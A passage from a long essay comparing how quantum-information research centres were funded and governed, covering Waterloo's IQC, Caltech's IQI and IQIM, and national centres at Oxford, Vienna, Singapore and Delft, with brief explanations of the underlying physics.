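A 2023 project shows how this arrangement can work. Jonathan Baugh, a chemistry professor at IQC, wanted a material for Majorana qubits, which are still theoretical. They would spread their information over separate places, so a disturbance in one place should do less damage. The semiconductor indium antimonide looked suitable, but researchers had struggled to make good devices from it. Zbigniew Wasilewski, an engineering professor, had a group that could grow the crystals one layer of atoms at a time. Annelise Bergeron, a doctoral student in physics, made the crystals into devices in the university's shared fabrication facility and tested them at very low temperatures in strong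 magnetic fields. The team has not made a Majorana qubit, but it found a method that repeatedly gave good results. The work needed three departments and equipment that few professors could afford alone.

### Who could decide what

IQC has a board and a director, as Perimeter does, but IQC's have less power. The table shows the arrangements that Industry Canada described in 2013.

| Body | Members | Role |
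|---|---|---|
| Academic departments | Waterloo's ordinary departments | Appoint, assess, promote and give tenure to professors |
| Executive committee | The university's vice-president for research and the deans of mathematics, science and engineering | Reviews IQC's academic direction, annual budget and large purchases |
| Board of directors | Prominent people from universities, business and government | Meets twice a year to advise on finance, planning, outreach and commercial work |
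| Scientific advisory committee | Seven outside specialists in quantum information | Advises on research and recruitment, and reports to the executive committee |
| Executive director | One person | Runs the institute and tells heads of department what each member has contributed |
| IQC faculty meeting | The institute's professors | Discusses hiring, visitors and the graduate programme every month |

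The university therefore had ultimate control. IQC's director could identify a promising researcher and offer a laboratory, but a department also had to want that person. The scientific advisers could recommend a change of direction but could not enforce it. The dean of science originally managed the federal grant, but the university later gave that job to the executive committee because IQC's work crossed several faculties.

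A donor on IQC's board could advise on strategy but could not remove the director, whereas Perimeter's board in effect removed Burton by declining to renew his contract. Lazaridis had other ways to make his views known, since he had long served on the university's board of governors and was chancellor of the university from 2003 to 2009.

### The C$300 million plan

In 2008 IQC launched a project to raise and spend C$300 million. It wanted C$80 million for a building, C$20 million for equipment, up to C$100 million for staff, training and other programmes, and C$100 million for an endowment. Lazaridis had pledged C$50 million in 2007. Ontario contributed, and in 2009 the federal government promised C$50 million over five years.

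The Mike and Ophelia Lazaridis Quantum-Nano Centre opened in September 2012. It cost about C$160 million, twice the C$80 million in IQC's plan. The planned figure was probably IQC's half, because IQC shares the building with the university's nanotechnology institute and an engineering programme. The building limits vibration, changes in temperature and stray electromagnetic fields, any of which can ruin an experiment on qubits. It gave IQC almost 52,000 square feet of laboratories and a share of a cleanroom for making devices.

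Quantum Valley Investments says the university built the centre with C$50 million from Lazaridis, matching sums from the two governments and C$10 million from Doug Fregin, a total of C$160 million. But the federal accounts show that only C$25.5 million of the federal grant went on the building, so some of the construction money must have come from elsewhere. The rest of the grant paid for equipment (C$5.4 million) and for people and operations (C$19.1 million, including C$3.1 million for communications and outreach).

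IQC does not seem to have raised the endowment. Industry Canada described the endowment as a plan in 2013, and ISED's 2021 evaluation did not mention one. IQC has also kept returning to the federal government for fairly short grants. ISED lists C$15 million over three years from the 2014 budget, C$10 million over two years from 2017 and C$15 million over three years from 2018. Another C$10 million over two years came in 2022. In 2024 the government committed C$18.4 million over five years, according to the Institute for Quantum Computing (2024).

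The last of these comes to about C$3.7 million a year. A C$100 million endowment paying out 4% a year would have provided C$4 million, so it could have replaced the federal grant indefinitely. The donors and governments paid for a large building and many young researchers, but IQC still had to ask for a good part of its running costs every few years.

### Fast growth in students, slow growth in professors

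The two federal evaluations give the following figures for IQC's size.

| Academic year | Faculty | Postdocs | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 18 | 20 | 48 |
| 2012–13 | 17 | 40 | 96 |
| 2014–15 | 23 | 46 | 126 |
| 2019–20 | 32 | 65 | 203 |

In the first three years of the federal grant, the numbers of postdocs and students doubled while the number of professors fell by one. This is roughly what one would expect if departments were the bottleneck, because a postdoc does not use up a professorship. Mosca had run into the same difficulty in 1999.

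There are other explanations, though. IQC's managers and advisers told Industry Canada that competition for senior researchers was fierce and that they preferred to hire well rather than quickly. Experimenters also need laboratories, and the new ones did not open until 2012. After that IQC added about two professors a year, and it recruited ten experimenters between 2014 and 2020 with help to set up their laboratories. Space and money were evidently part of the problem. Universities rarely publicise decisions to turn down a candidate, so it is hard to know how often a department rejected someone IQC wanted.

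IQC has had trouble reaching its faculty targets. In 2013 it was aiming for 33, and ISED later judged it on track for 39 by 2023, but by 2025 it had 30, two fewer than in 2019–20. It had 53 postdocs in 2023–24 and, by its own count, 49 in 2025. The end of Ontario's operating support in 2018–19 may have contributed to the decline.

Departmental control over hiring is useful because a physics department that will work with a colleague for thirty years has a strong reason to check that the person is a good physicist and not merely fashionable. The same caution is a handicap in a new field, where the department may have nobody able to judge candidates. IQC's outside advisers could help assess them but could not vote on appointments.

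### What the university supplied

The case for building inside a university is partly that the institute can train many students. In 2019–20 IQC had about three graduate students for every postdoc. Perimeter had 84 postdocs and 77 resident doctoral students, whose degrees had to come from universities. Perimeter mostly gives independence to people who already have doctorates, whereas IQC trains large numbers of newcomers. A field short of trained people probably needs an institute like IQC more.

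Laboratories are even harder to build from scratch. IQC's researchers told Industry Canada that having so much equipment on one site let them control an experiment from making the device to measuring it. The university spread the cost by opening its fabrication facility to others, and in 2019–20 the users included 195 researchers from 59 groups across Canada. Belonging to a university also brought in public money. In 2016 Waterloo won C$76.3 million for quantum technologies from a federal fund for universities. Perimeter's scientists could apply for fewer kinds of federal grant, and usually needed a university post to do so.

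Building inside a university also makes the work more permanent. The university employs IQC's professors, so if the donor lost interest or the institute closed, they would keep their jobs and go on teaching quantum information in departments that had none of it in 1998. Laflamme, for example, remained a professor when his term as director ended in 2017, whereas Burton had left Perimeter altogether. Lazaridis and the university also put C$8 million into a research chair for Laflamme, as the University of Waterloo announced.

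Half of the 28 professors who answered ISED's survey said that access to Perimeter's researchers had helped attract them to IQC. ISED also found that all of Perimeter's associate faculty in quantum information were professors at IQC, so the two institutes depended on each other. A donor who copied IQC at a university with no similar institute nearby might find recruitment harder.

### IQC since Laflamme

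Laflamme ran IQC for fifteen years, and by the university's count it attracted C$530 million in that time. From 2003 he also directed the quantum information programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (Do, 2025, *In Memoriam*). That programme connects researchers at different universities through meetings and small flexible grants, so it reaches people who would never move to Waterloo. He later helped to lead the advisory council for Canada's national quantum strategy. He died of cancer in June 2025, aged 64.

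Finding a lasting successor took time. Kevin Resch, an experimental physicist, signed the institute's *Interim Executive Director message* in 2019, and the computer scientist John Watrous also served as interim director. Norbert Lütkenhaus, who works on quantum cryptography, held the permanent post by 2024 and, according to the University of Waterloo's *A century of quantum*, still held it in late 2025. Watrous has since taken a new post at IQC to expand its teaching.

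IQC's members, associates and affiliates received close to C$25 million in funding in 2024–25, and its wider community had over 300 researchers. Six of the professors came from engineering, according to the University of Waterloo's *Leader in quantum innovation remembered* (2025). The university also offers a master's degree in physics with a specialisation in quantum technology, which IQC promotes as a route into industry. Some of IQC's work has moved outside the university. In 2022 it set up a non-profit company, IQC Canada Inc., to give commercial support to research that had outgrown an academic setting.

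## The view that a small grant and free postdocs are enough: Caltech's Institute for Quantum Information

In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that had already cost about US$2 billion. John Preskill had expected its results to occupy physicists of his generation for years. While he waited for them, he had been studying black holes and what they do to information, so he already knew a little quantum information theory. In 1994 Artur Ekert came to Caltech and mentioned Shor's algorithm. Preskill told Zierler that he had known of Richard Feynman's interest in quantum computers but hadn't seen the point of them. Shor's result changed his mind, because it meant that the problems people can ever solve depend on whether the world is quantum.

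His colleague Jeff Kimble ran a quantum optics laboratory, which studied how single atoms interact with single photons. Particle physicists tended to look down on such work, since they could usually predict the results with pencil and paper. Quantum computing raised the possibility of experiments whose results nobody could calculate. Preskill and Kimble started holding joint group meetings, which they called the Quantum Computing Club. With three others, they won the DARPA grant that a new programme manager later cut short. The money paid for Alexei Kitaev's year at Caltech and helped Kimble do his first teleportation experiment.

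### Finding Kitaev

Preskill had asked colleagues whom he should invite, and heard indirectly that the theorist Richard Jozsa had met an amazing young Russian at a conference in Japan. This was Kitaev, who worked at the Landau Institute. In 1994 he had learned that Shor could factor large numbers, but he couldn't get the paper, which was being emailed among people he didn't know. So he worked out his own algorithm, which was more general than Shor's.

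Kitaev first visited in 1997. Over coffee on the first day, he described a quantum computer that would resist errors by its nature. It would use anyons, particle-like disturbances that can exist in a thin layer of material. When certain anyons move around one another, the change in the state of the whole group depends on how their paths wind around each other, not on the exact routes. The information isn't stored at any one spot, so noise at one spot can't damage it. Preskill understood the idea within 15 minutes. He had worked on both anyons and error correction, but it had never occurred to him that they were connected.

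Kitaev came back the next year, and he and Preskill taught a course together. When the NSF grant arrived in 2000, Preskill hired him first. A professorship would have required Caltech's usual appointments process, but a grant-funded research post needed only a committee's approval. The post led to a permanent job when Caltech later made Kitaev a professor.

### A grant for theory

Preskill and Kimble sat on the steering committee of the 1999 workshop where the field made its case to NSF, and a year later they were among the first to benefit. Their grant came from a programme that mostly supported practical computing but also funded what Preskill called "a lunatic fringe of blue sky research". Mike Foster, the NSF official in charge, turned down the laboratories they had also asked for. Preskill says he would never have thought of asking for an institute if Kimble, the experimenter, had not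 pushed him.

IQI had no rooms of its own at first. Richard Murray, who chaired the engineering division, found it space in two existing buildings, where it stayed until 2009. Preskill told Caltech that he isn't sure what the institute would have done without that space.

### How it worked

Preskill modelled IQI on Caltech's particle theory group, where a large Department of Energy grant and the university's own funds had long paid for postdocs. He wanted to bring in the best young scientists, give them a lot of freedom and make sure they had different backgrounds but something to talk about. He put computer scientists in offices with physicists.

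In 2022 Zierler, by then director of Caltech's oral history project, interviewed several of the people Preskill had hired. In *Debbie Leung* (2022), Leung recalled a corridor of ten postdocs, two to an office, with two more in another building. Most had been rather isolated during their doctorates. Jobs in the field were so rare that competing seemed pointless, and she and her officemate, Patrick Hayden, applied to the same places and shared what they knew. They considered both applying for general physics posts, in case two applications persuaded the recruiters to take quantum information seriously.

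Guifré Vidal arrived in 2001 and stayed for four years without writing a paper with Preskill. According to Zierler's *Guifre Vidal* (2022), he once asked Preskill what he should work on, and Preskill answered, "What you're doing." Vidal was never sure whether this was a compliment or a way of getting rid of him.

Preskill also invited nearly everyone in the field to visit. In *Quantum's Hub*, Shamout quotes Dave Bacon, whose office was next to the meeting room, as saying that it felt as if "all of quantum computing was flowing through that place". Some guests were students. Frank Verstraete began coming for a month at a time when he was a doctoral student in Belgium with an adviser who knew nothing about quantum computing.

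The postdocs did have one fixed obligation, a group meeting every Wednesday at about five o'clock where each person explained what they had done that week. Preskill took notes and asked questions. Leung's mentor had warned her that if Preskill stopped writing, she had lost his attention. After the reports, one member gave a longer talk, and there was a free dinner. When a meeting ran late, Preskill would toss a coin to decide which half of the room should report. Liang Jiang, a postdoc from 2009 to 2012, recalled in Zierler's *Liang Jiang* (2022) that by his time Preskill had limited each report to one minute because people got carried away.

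Vidal found the meetings "a bit of a pain", chiefly because he could see the food arriving while people were still talking. Verstraete, a postdoc from 2004 to 2006, thinks they were the reason IQI worked. In Zierler's *Frank Verstraete* (2022), he describes watching other people's ideas change from week to week and become much more interesting. Everyone also wanted to have something to report by Wednesday. Nobody at IQI told the postdocs what to work on, but a room full of clever people asked them about their work every week, which demanded much more of them than leaving them alone would have.

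### A result from one afternoon

Matthew Hastings, one of Preskill's visitors, gave a talk about a limit on how fast influence can spread through a system of particles that interact only with their neighbours. The mathematical physicists Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson had proved in 1972 that this limit exists. According to Verstraete, nobody in the audience had heard of their result.

Verstraete was trying to work out how hard it is to create topological order, the kind of entanglement behind Kitaev's error-resistant computer. A simpler case shows how the speed limit helps. Take a row of $n$ qubits and consider the states

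$$\frac{|00\ldots0\rangle + |11\ldots1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|00\ldots0\rangle - |11\ldots1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Someone who can examine any part of the row, but never all of it, can't tell the two apart.

Now suppose an experimenter could make the first state quickly, starting with every qubit at 0 and letting neighbours interact. Running the procedure backwards would return the first state to a row of zeros. The second state would have to become something else, because a reversible procedure can't turn two different states into the same one. But influence travels only a few places in a short time, so testing one qubit after the reversal amounts to testing a short stretch of the row before the reversal, and the two states look identical on a short stretch. After the reversal, every qubit in the second row must therefore also be 0, which is a contradiction. So no quick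 procedure exists, and the time needed must grow in proportion to the length of the row.

The states in this example are fragile, since measuring a single qubit destroys the superposition. Topologically ordered states also hide information from anyone who looks at only a small region, but they don't have that weakness. After the talk, Verstraete, Hastings and Sergey Bravyi, another IQI postdoc, sat down together and showed within a few hours that these states can't be made quickly either. Experimenters can get round the limit by measuring some of the qubits during the process and acting on the results. Physicists now routinely use the speed limit to think about how quantum information spreads.

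Preskill's arrangements contributed directly to this. The visitor programme brought Hastings, who knew about the speed limit, to people who were thinking about Kitaev's states, and none of them needed permission to spend the rest of the day on a new problem. Verstraete says the result can't be very deep if they solved it in a few hours, and he takes this as a sign that they were working in a golden age.

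### What freedom produced, and who found it hard

Bravyi and Kitaev also found a way to turn many imperfect magic states into a few nearly perfect ones. Verstraete remembers wondering why somebody as clever as Bravyi was working on problems that looked uninteresting. Ten years later, he says, everybody was working on them. This is a better argument for giving researchers freedom than happy memories are, because Verstraete was an expert working in the same corridor, and he might well have turned down Bravyi's plans if he had been reviewing them.

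Vidal and Verstraete shared an office and worked on tensor networks, which are compact descriptions of systems with many particles. A full description of 100 qubits takes about $10^{30}$ numbers. A tensor network replaces them with a small table for each qubit, linked to the tables of its neighbours. With 200 numbers in each table, the total is 20,000. Tensor networks work well when each part of the system is only modestly entangled with the rest, which is typical of materials in their lowest-energy state. They let ordinary computers simulate many systems that had seemed too hard to simulate.

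IQI deserves only part of the credit. The physicist Steve White had invented a successful method of this kind about ten years earlier, before anyone understood it in terms of entanglement, and Verstraete had started working on the subject at a Max Planck institute in Munich. He and Vidal pursued different approaches and never wrote a paper together at Caltech. Vidal says he remembers only collaboration, though he concedes that the office was small for their egos. Verstraete thinks they were competing, in a healthy way.

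IQI didn't suit everyone. Verstraete says it was a fantastic place for people who already knew what they wanted to work on, but must have been very frustrating for those who did not, because the Wednesday meetings made it obvious who was getting results. He also remembers doctoral students who were unhappy that their offices were in a different building from the postdocs. Leung, however, says the students worked closely with the postdocs and wrote excellent papers, and jokes that Preskill merely paid for them. The interviewer worked for Caltech, and all the interviewees went on to good careers, so the postdocs who struggled appear only in other people's accounts.

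### From IQI to IQIM

NSF renewed its support in 2005 and again in 2008, when it awarded US$3.84 million, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. By then experimenters were getting much better at controlling qubits, and ideas about entanglement were turning out to be useful for understanding materials. Jiang remembers that Gil Refael and Jason Alicea, who studied the theory of materials, were already coming to the Wednesday meetings, and he began working with them.

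Preskill, Kimble and the experimental physicist Jim Eisenstein, who called themselves "the three J's", were campaigning for the laboratories that NSF had refused to fund in 2000. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation had given Caltech money to spend as it chose, and the university used some of it to start a Center for Exotic Quantum Systems, which opened in 2010, according to Engineering & Science's *Full Circle Physics* (2015). Preskill says that this seed money emboldened the three to apply for one of NSF's Physics Frontiers Centers. NSF received more than 50 proposals and planned to start only one or two new centres.

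They won in 2011. NSF promised US$12.6 million over five years, about two and a half times as much per year as IQI's original grant, and Caltech merged IQI and the Moore-funded centre into the Institute for Quantum Information and Matter (IQIM). Kimble became director, with Preskill as one of three codirectors. Caltech's president, Jean-Lou Chameau, told Caltech's press office that the foundation's unrestricted money had "a dramatic effect" on NSF's decision. Chameau had reason to credit a donor, but Preskill's account agrees with his.

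The new institute had 16 core professors, and quantum information theory was now only one of its four areas. The others were materials with many interacting particles, quantum optics, and the quantum behaviour of mechanical objects, some large enough to see. Oskar Painter, an applied physicist, gave an example of how the experimenters benefited. His group had started to build superconducting quantum circuits. This type of hardware was more than ten years old, but the best ideas for using it were new, and some came from Preskill, Kitaev and their postdocs along the corridor.

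Preskill says that many of Caltech's current quantum faculty have arrived since 2012 and that having a coherent centre helped to recruit them. He adds that a federal grant does not pay for professorships. Universities everywhere were hiring more in quantum science by then, so Caltech would probably have made some of these appointments anyway.

Amazon opened its AWS Center for Quantum Computing on Caltech's campus in 2021, with IQIM professors in charge. Some researchers have positions at both Amazon and Caltech. Steve Flammia, for instance, was a principal scientist at Amazon with a cross-appointment at Caltech when he spoke to Zierler (2022) in *Steve Flammia*. Former IQIM students and postdocs returned to Pasadena to work at the center.

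In 2023 NSF renewed IQIM for six years with US$13.8 million, according to Caltech. This is US$2.3 million a year, slightly less than the 2011 award even before inflation. Other funders have paid for the expensive additions. On 17 June 2026 Caltech dedicated the Ginsburg Center for Quantum Precision Measurement, a 70,000-square-foot building that will be IQIM's headquarters. Until then, Preskill said, "We have been scattered across campus." Caltech's *Ginsburg Center for Quantum Precision Hosts Dedication Ceremony* lists the main donors as Allen and Charlotte Ginsburg, the chip company Broadcom, the Duan family and the Sherman Fairchild Foundation. The laboratories are 28 feet underground on a single concrete slab, which protects them from traffic vibration. A bridge connects the top floor to the particle theory group whose habits Preskill had copied.

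So the best example of a publicly funded institute also ended up needing donors. But they gave after the research had succeeded, and Caltech put up a building for people it already employed. At Waterloo, Lazaridis had to give money before there were many results.

### Could another university copy it?

The grant of a million dollars a year covered only part of the institute's costs. Caltech paid the professors and supplied the offices, and private endowments paid for some of the postdocs. Leung held a Tolman fellowship, and others held Sherman Fairchild or Lee DuBridge fellowships. A new institute with the same grant but no rich host university would have supported fewer people.

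Caltech also had a reputation in the subject before it had an institute. Charles Bennett spent a sabbatical there in the early 1990s, when Seth Lloyd, another pioneer of quantum computing, was a postdoc, as Preskill recalled in The New Quantum Era's *Black hole physics and new states of quantum matter with John Preskill*. Preskill's lecture notes, which he put online for free, may have mattered even more. Verstraete says that his generation learned the subject from them. Even so, when Verstraete finished his doctorate with offers from both Caltech and Munich, he chose Munich first, because he expected to learn more from working closely with Ignacio Cirac, a leading theorist there. They talked for two or three hours a day. He moved to Caltech once he had more problems than time to solve them, and for him that was probably the right order. If every institute in a field were like IQI, it would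 be hard for people who still need teaching.

Kitaev's importance is difficult to judge. His ideas lay behind much of IQI's best work, including the result that followed Hastings's talk, but most of the postdocs rarely saw him. Verstraete tells of a colleague who was thrilled to be called to Kitaev's office to discuss a recent paper, but Kitaev wanted to know what software had drawn one of the figures. Few institutes will find another Kitaev, but they can search the way Preskill did. He asked around, read the papers of someone not yet famous, and paid for a visit before deciding on anything longer.

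Preskill himself may be harder to replace. Verstraete introduced weekly meetings in his own group at Ghent and says they don't work nearly as well, because his students feel he is bothering them with questions, whereas everyone at Caltech was in awe of Preskill. Vidal moved to Australia, where he hired postdocs to stand between him and his doctoral students, but ended up supervising both. He describes himself as a micromanager and says that if he was trying to imitate IQI, he "certainly failed big time". These were ordinary research groups with a professor's own students, not institutes, so they aren't quite fair tests, but they suggest that hiring good people and leaving them free is not enough.

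Timing probably helped most. In the early 2000s Preskill could get almost any postdoc he wanted because hardly anyone else was making offers, and he says there is far more competition now. The problems were also easier. Verstraete dates the golden age to 2000–2010, when a good idea fitted into a four-page paper. Afterwards papers became longer and more technical, and it was harder for a newcomer to stand out. In 2022 he still thought the best postdocs in the subject wanted to go to Caltech, but by then it had far more professors and a much larger grant. A donor with US$1 million a year would have to find a subject at a similar stage, with talented people and few employers, to expect similar results.

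A small institute also relies on other people's money to employ its researchers after they leave. IQI could keep a postdoc for only a few years, and Caltech had few permanent jobs to offer, so nearly everyone IQI hired had to find a post elsewhere. Leung went to IQC and Vidal moved from Australia to Perimeter, two institutes that Lazaridis had paid to start.

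## The view that governments should concentrate the field in national centres: Oxford, Vienna, Singapore and Delft

Artur Ekert brought news of Shor's algorithm to Caltech, helped get quantum information onto Perimeter's list of subjects and supervised Michele Mosca's doctorate at Oxford. But he struggled to keep people in his own group. In Mullins's *Cryptography, qubits and the art of being in two places at once* (2000), he said the difficulty was "finding the salaries to keep talented scientists in this country". Seven years later he was running a centre in Singapore with a founding grant of S$158 million.

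Supporters of national centres can point out that a few clever people can start a field with very little money, but experiments need laboratories, engineers and staff who stay longer than a postdoc does. A government can pay for all of these in one place. Britain, Austria, Singapore and the Netherlands have each tried this in quite different ways.

### Oxford's early hub

At a party in Texas in 1981, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch realised that computer scientists had always used the wrong physics, because they imagined machines that obey Newton's laws. In 1985 he published a description of a computer that would obey quantum theory instead. Ekert arrived in Oxford as a doctoral student in 1987. A few years later he had a junior fellowship at Merton College and a doctoral student of his own, and he and Deutsch had named their tiny team the Quantum Computation and Cryptography Group.

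After Shor's result, experimenters joined them. Andrew Steane began trapping ions (electrically charged atoms) in 1995, Jonathan Jones began work on nuclear magnetic resonance in 1996, and Dirk Bouwmeester came from Geneva in 1998 to work with photons. That year the group became the Centre for Quantum Computation. It was an alliance of research groups inside the university, and nobody had planned it as a national centre.

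Its best-known contribution to building quantum computers needed no laboratory. *The Age of the Qubit*, a British guide to the field, credits Steane and Shor with the first quantum error correction. Steane's version adapts a code from ordinary computing. Number seven bits from 1 to 7, and choose their values so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- bits 1, 3, 5 and 7
- bits 2, 3, 6 and 7
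- bits 4, 5, 6 and 7

If bit 5 flips, the first and last groups become odd. Adding the first numbers in those two groups, 1 + 4, gives the position of the error. Steane applied the same three checks twice to seven qubits, once for flips and once for sign errors, so his code needed two fewer qubits than Shor's.

The centre's researchers relied on funding from several sources. *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications*, a doctoral thesis, was supported by a scholarship from a Brazilian government agency, a British award for overseas students and some travel money from an Oxford college. Several researchers also left for other institutions, which was excellent for the field but rather bad for Oxford. Lucien Hardy, who supervised the thesis, left for Perimeter in 2002, and Ekert took a professorship in Cambridge the same year. Mosca had already gone back to Waterloo,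 and Patrick Hayden, another of Ekert's students, had gone to Caltech.

State funding came late. In 2004 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder of physics, announced a collaboration led by Andrew Briggs, an Oxford professor of nanomaterials. According to EPSRC's *Making a quantum leap in information processing* (2004), the collaboration would receive £10 million from the council and £0.5 million from the Ministry of Defence over five years. Nine organisations shared the money, an average of about £230,000 a year each. That pays for a few postdocs and some equipment, so the collaboration was closer to a network than to a concentrated centre.

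### A target of 400 qubits

Britain changed its approach in 2013, when the government promised £270 million over five years for quantum technology. EPSRC used part of it to create four hubs, each led by one university with partners elsewhere. Blackwell, the EPSRC official in charge of the subject, says the share for NQIT, the Oxford-led computing hub, was £38 million.

NQIT aimed to build a machine of 20 linked cells with 20 qubits each. Cells make sense because a few ions in a trap are much easier to control than hundreds. To link two traps, experimenters make an ion in each trap emit a photon entangled with that ion. The two photons meet at a beam splitter, and if the detectors behind it give the right reading, the ions are left entangled even though they have never been near each other.

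By the time NQIT ended in 2019, it had linked one node to another with a combination of speed and accuracy that QCS Hub's *About the Hub* calls world-leading. It had not built anything like the 20-cell machine, and anyone judging the hub strictly by that target would have closed it. The goal still seems to have been useful, because it required the groups to work on links, which any large machine of this type will need. The programme also brought in equipment. Joe Goodwin, an Oxford physicist on the team, said in UKRI's *Networked Quantum Computing* (2021) that it had completely transformed what the group had to work with.

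The government renewed it instead, and a second Oxford-led hub started in late 2019. A third, QCI3, has more than 50 investigators at 18 institutions, and companies have pledged £9.9 million, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford Quantum Hub to Tackle Key Challenges in Quantum Technologies*. Knight and Walmsley (2019), in *UK national quantum technology programme*, put the total British commitment at more than £1 billion over ten years and described a "step change" in the country's capabilities. Walmsley had directed NQIT, so he was partly assessing his own work.

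Britain has also built a single national laboratory, after twenty years without one. The National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) opened at Harwell, near Oxford, in 2024. It started with £93 million of public money and later received another £50 million, according to Harwell Campus' *UK National Quantum Computing Centre opens at Harwell*. At the opening it had 12 quantum computers in development, and private companies were leading eight of them (UKRI's *Science minister opens National Quantum Computing Centre*). NQCC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists more than 133 partner organisations and 77 skilled jobs. The centre's main job is to get machines built and used, while universities still do most of the training.

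### An academy institute in Vienna and Innsbruck

Austria placed the field under an existing body, the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which runs its own research institutes. In 2003 the Academy founded the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information (IQOQI), with sites in Vienna and Innsbruck. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (2024) credits the country's strength in the subject to Anton Zeilinger, Rainer Blatt, Hans Briegel, Rudolf Grimm and Peter Zoller.

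These were established scientists with university posts. Zoller, for example, had been a full professor at Innsbruck since 1994, and he kept that chair when he became a scientific director of the new institute (European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Peter Zoller*). The Academy gave more resources to professors whom physics departments had already hired, so it did not need to persuade a department that quantum information was respectable. The universities continued to supply the students, and in Vienna their joint doctoral programmes now have candidates from 40 countries, according to *Quantum Science at the University of Vienna*.

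Much of the work recognised by Zeilinger's 2022 Nobel Prize is older than IQOQI, although the Academy's president, Heinz Faßmann, cited the prize as proof of Austria's leading role. In Innsbruck in 1997, Zeilinger's group carried out one of the first teleportation experiments. In 2000, physicists at the University of Vienna used entangled photons to encrypt a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, a prehistoric statuette, and sent it through 360 metres of fibre. The Academy sensibly backed people who had already shown that they were exceptional, but this makes it hard to say how much its institute added.

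A better example of what it added is an experiment that Zeilinger's group and its partners reported in 2007. They produced entangled photons on La Palma, measured one of each pair there, and sent the other 144 kilometres through the air to a telescope on Tenerife. The measurements still agreed more often than they could have if the photons' responses had been fixed in advance. An experiment like this needs telescopes, lasers and several institutions, so a professor with two students and a small grant would struggle to run it.

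The Vienna site also complicates the argument for Perimeter. Two of the Vienna group leaders, Časlav Brukner and Markus Müller, work on quantum foundations, as Hardy does in Waterloo. So an academy with a tradition of basic research, and not only a private donor, would fund the field, at least in a country whose most famous physicist cared about the subject.

The two sites have since become independent institutes. According to IQOQI, Innsbruck's research ranges from foundations to sensors and quantum computing, while Vienna concentrates on foundations, quantum information and space-time. Zeilinger still has one of the nine groups that IQOQI Vienna lists.

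### Singapore hires a director

In 1998 four physicists at the National University of Singapore, Kwek Leong Chuan, Lai Choy Heng, Oh Choo Hiap and Kuldip Singh, started informal seminars. Their group became known as "quantum lah", after a word Singaporeans add to the ends of sentences. A government research agency funded the group in 2002, which led to several faculty appointments, according to the Centre for Quantum Technologies' *What we do*.

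Meanwhile, Singapore was planning a series of university centres that could compete with the best in the world. Tony Tan, who chaired the National Research Foundation and later became the country's president, played a major part in choosing quantum technology for the first. The Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) opened at the National University of Singapore in December 2007. Ekert, who had held a chair at the university since 2006 alongside one at Oxford, directed the centre until July 2020.

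The foundation and the Ministry of Education provided the founding grant of S$158 million. If it lasted until the next award in 2014, it came to roughly S$24 million a year, well over ten times what IQI had started with. It paid for both theorists and laboratories, a combination NSF had declined to fund at Caltech.

Ekert arrived with a problem he wanted to solve. *$150 Million*, a post on Dave Bacon's blog, quotes him on cryptography so secure "that you don't even have to trust equipment" from the seller. This sounds impossible, since a dishonest manufacturer could build a machine that outputs numbers the manufacturer already knows.

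The solution uses the two-player game that players can win about 85% of the time with entangled qubits, but at most 75% of the time with answers prepared in advance. The users use up some of their supposedly entangled qubits to play it. They can score close to 85% only if the qubits are almost perfectly entangled, and then the results are random and nobody else can have a copy. The score therefore lets them check the equipment without opening it, as long as it isn't secretly sending their results to someone.

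Theorists in several countries developed this idea, including Valerio Scarani, who moved to CQT in its first year. It took fifteen years to demonstrate in the laboratory. In 2022 David Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford used two linked ion traps to make a secret key in this way, and a team in Munich reported a related experiment with Scarani and another Singapore theorist, Charles Lim. The Oxford experiment depended on the sort of link that NQIT had funded, so work towards a British engineering target helped a theoretical programme supported by a Singaporean grant.

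Ekert doesn't seem to have made everyone at CQT work on cryptography, though he had enough money to do so. In 2019 some of the centre's researchers won an Ig Nobel prize, which honours research that makes people laugh and then think, for showing that living and dead cockroaches lose their magnetism at different rates. Ekert wrote that he would add it to his after-dinner repertoire. In another message he praised the centre's outreach staff for helping to show local taxpayers that their money had been well spent.

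### Fifteen years and then a new job

Ekert knew that the centre depended on the government. In 2012 he told a Singapore newspaper that very major breakthroughs would happen there "if the funding continues", according to the Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Thinker, diver, pilot, code-breaker* (2012).

The National Research Foundation continued to fund CQT, giving it S$36.9 million for its core costs from 2014, less than a quarter of the founding grant (Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Singapore's National Research Foundation awards CQT $36.9 million funding* (2014)). The two sums are not quite comparable, since the founding grant also had to pay for setting up the centre. The scheme limited its centres to 15 years, so CQT had to leave it in December 2022 regardless of its performance.

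The government announced a National Quantum Strategy in May 2024, with close to S$300 million over five years. In January 2025 it made CQT the flagship national centre, with research groups at three universities and a government agency. The director, José Ignacio Latorre, now reports to an independent governing board and has to coordinate quantum researchers across the country. CQT has more influence than it had under Ekert, but it also has to serve a national plan whose funding runs out around 2029.

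### Delft adds engineers

Delft University of Technology already had a strong group of physicists when it proposed QuTech. Leo Kouwenhoven, Ronald Hanson, Lieven Vandersypen and Leo DiCarlo were working on different types of solid-state qubit. A Dutch research programme had supported them since 2004, and a large European grant since 2012. They lacked computer scientists, electrical engineers and people experienced in making prototypes reliable. QuTech's *Our organisation* describes this as the need for a "different complementary mindset", which the university looked for at TNO, the applied research organisation.

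TU Delft and TNO announced QuTech in October 2013. In June 2015 six parties, including two ministries and the national research council, NWO, signed an agreement worth €135 million over ten years. QuTech's *Investment Quantum Technology* (2015) states that the aim is to develop the building blocks for the first quantum computer. NWO-I's *135 million euros for development of quantum computers* (2015) adds that Dutch companies and scientists should benefit quickly.

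The agreement tied some public money to private money. About €9.25 million of TNO's contribution was a government allowance that depended on companies putting in €1 million a year (QuTech's *Appendix financials*). The research council also spent €3.75 million on a partnership with Microsoft. Tying the money together gives companies more influence than their own payments would, because a professor who loses a corporate partner may also lose a public subsidy.

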